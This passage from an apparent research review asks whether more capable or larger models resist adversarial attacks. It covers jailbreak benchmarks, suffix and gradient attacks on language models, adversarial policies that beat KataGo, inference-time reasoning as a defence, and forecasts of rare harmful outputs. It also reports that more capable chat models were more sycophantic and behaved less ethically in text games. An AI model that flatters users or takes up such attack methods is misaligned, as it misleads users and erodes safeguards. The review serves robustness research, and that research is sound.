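Ren and colleagues call the first kind of test static and the second dynamic. ANLI and ImageNet-A show how a dynamic test can become static. Both began as searches for the failures of particular models, but for any later model they are collections of hard questions. A fixed adversarial test set therefore measures average-case performance, because no attacker is choosing inputs to fool the model being tested. AdvGLUE's correlation with capability may have little to do with its adversarial alterations, since scores on the benchmark it was built from have a similar correlation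 (61.7 percent).

The negative correlations are weaker evidence for the rule than they look. The three jailbreak sets use prompts from an existing collection of transferred attacks, not attacks fitted to each model. These sets are therefore also fixed, and adaptation cannot explain why capable models did no better on them. One possible reason is that developers differ in how much they train their models to refuse, regardless of capability. A weak model may also answer a harmful request too badly for the answer to count as a successful attack.

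Projected gradient descent adapts to each model, but Ren and colleagues ran it on adversarially trained models and tested ordinary models on ImageNet-A. Most of the adversarially trained models were copies of a few architectures trained with different perturbation budgets. Training with a larger perturbation budget usually improves accuracy under strong attack and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. The −41.8 percent correlation is therefore weak evidence about what happens as ordinary models become more capable.

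The same study contains counterexamples to the first half of the rule. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the user's preferred answer (capability had a correlation of −66.8 percent with safety on this measure). They also tended to behave less ethically in text adventure games (−49.9 percent). Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent with accuracy. All of these results are averages over fixed inputs, with no search for failures. The first half of the rule therefore holds for tests of what a model can do, but not for tests of how it tends to behave.

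### What size alone does for language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers and attacked them by searching for a short string of text to add to each input. They measured attack success as the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turned into errors, so larger models did not look more robust just because they were more accurate before the attack. They also adjusted the attack's strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0 and 100 percent, which avoids the floor problem.

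Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters, but under 20 percent of the time against one with about 12 billion. In spam detection, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

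In the Qwen2.5 tests, robustness rose steadily with size only in the one that measured whether models refused harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had received. In their adversarial training experiments, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. At every size tested, an attacker could keep a 2 percent success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued.

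Other tests of size found no reliable benefit either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked reward models, which score other models' answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences into the text fooled larger models more often, though the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to make 22 models break their rules while acting as agents. About 3 percent of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, with many exceptions.

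The measured benefit of size also depends on the kind of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate of a gradient-based search within ten steps fell from 99 to 73 percent, while that of prompts built from fixed templates fell only from 99 to 94 percent. The computation needed for an attack to work on half of the requests rose about 20-fold for the search and 2.8-fold for the templates. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger model, since the largest has 14 times as many parameters and the same number of search steps would therefore take about 14 times as much computation.

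### A superhuman Go program

Go is a harder test of the rule because the best programs play far better than any person, and an opponent can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) still trained an adversary that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading program. The adversary does not play Go well, but it wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts can learn to beat KataGo the same way.

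KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from this attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the original adversary then won none of its games against the strengthened program. But after they trained the adversary further against that program, the adversary won 92 percent of its games. The further training took 8 percent of the computation used for the defence, and the adversary's new strategy was a slight variation on its old one.

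Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and separately replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. New adversaries beat both versions. This strongly supports the third premise, because the program was already superhuman on average and had trained on many examples of the attack.

### More computation at inference

Without any change to their parameters, models can also use more computation when they answer, which reasoning models do by writing out intermediate steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each problem. In one task, the models had to do arithmetic while ignoring inserted text meant to change the answer. With more reasoning, the attacks' success rate often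 fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Longer reasoning worked best where the rules were clear. Attackers could often word a harmful request so that it did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not stop these attacks. It also helped little against adversarial images, where the most reasoning reduced attack success only from 46 to 39 percent.

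In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose as an explanation that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If an attack has already made the image encoder misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong description.

To test this, they used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. They asked about an object's shape, colour or texture, and perturbed the image to force a wrong answer. They also added a correct written description to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it to increase computation. The table lists the average number of attack steps before the model gave the wrong answer.

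| Adversarial training | Attack budget | No description | Description once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The version with extensive adversarial training gained the most, and light training helped more at the smaller budget, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the largest gain came from adding the description once, which gave the model the answer as well as more text to process. Repeating it four more times added about 12 steps, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the averages.

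A second experiment used ordinary written reasoning and 200 images that other researchers had perturbed to fool different models. Reasoning raised accuracy by 9.5 and 11 points in the two adversarially trained versions and by 6.5 points in the ordinary one. Two much larger models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters and no adversarial training, gained 5 and 0.5 points. Only the adversarially trained versions had statistically significant gains, but with so few images, the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points could easily be due to chance.

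Longer reasoning can also make a model easier to attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust when the intermediate steps were hidden, but less robust when attackers had access to them. Go programs use extra computation to examine more positions before each move. KataGo is superhuman at 64 positions per move, but one of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 56 percent of games against a later version that examined 65,536.

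In these results, computation at inference improves resistance to some adversarial searches. They are consistent with the weaker version of the rule, but they rule out the stronger claim that only adversarial training can improve resistance.

### The worst of many ordinary queries

A widely used model answers so many queries that rare failures will occur even if nobody searches for them. If the model fails on query i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then:

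probability of at least one failure in n queries = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure in n queries is at most n times the average of the pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of failure on query i. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is about 63 percent.

Testing only one answer per request hides most of this risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6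 percent but reached 63.9 percent, and Phi-4 went from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. Models with similar results on a short test can therefore differ greatly in their rare failures.

The rare failures are still partly predictable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query in a small test set was to produce a particular harmful output. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries:

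−ln(−ln p) ≈ a · ln n + c

Here p is the highest failure probability expected among n queries, and a and c come from the fit. Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across the experiments on the riskiest query, this method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method based on the whole distribution, including typical queries. The useful information is therefore in the few riskiest queries, and is lost when failure rates are averaged.

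Angell and colleagues made similar predictions from reworded requests, using 30 percent of them to predict the worst case among the rest. But both studies assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

### Whether adaptation is the dividing line

These forecasts suggest that the split depends on whether the test adapts to the model, not on whether it measures the average or the worst case. Ordinary testing can predict the worst result from 90,000 random queries, even though that is a worst case. The Go results also fit this explanation, since the original and retrained adversaries used nearly the same strategy, but only the retrained one, which had adapted to the strengthened program, could beat it. In vision, Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models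 failed less often under distortions that did not depend on the model being tested.

The bound on rare failures helps explain why adaptation matters. If a test takes the worst result from a fixed list of K inputs, the chance of any failure is at most K times the average failure rate. For a short list, a large enough fall in average error must also improve the worst case. But a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each of a photograph's 150,528 colour values, so the number of possible images has more than 143,000 digits. The bound is not useful for a set that large at any achievable average error. An attacker could not try every image, but can use information about the model to find one that causes an error.

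However, attacks that adapt to the model do not fully explain the split. The jailbreak sets in Ren and colleagues' study were fixed, and more capable models did no better on them. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, size helped less against fixed templates than against a search that adapted to the model. That search ran for only ten steps, compared with up to 128 in some of Howe and colleagues' experiments, so a longer one might have reduced the advantage of size. Fixed attacks can also keep working because models share weaknesses, as the high transfer rates on commercial models showed.

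The view that the split depends on whether the test adapts is therefore better supported for abilities, such as recognising objects or winning at Go, than for tendencies, such as refusing requests. More capable models usually do better on a fixed test of ability, even one made from earlier attacks, but they may not do better when an attacker can search for new ones. For tendencies, developers' training choices can matter more than capability whether or not the test adapts.
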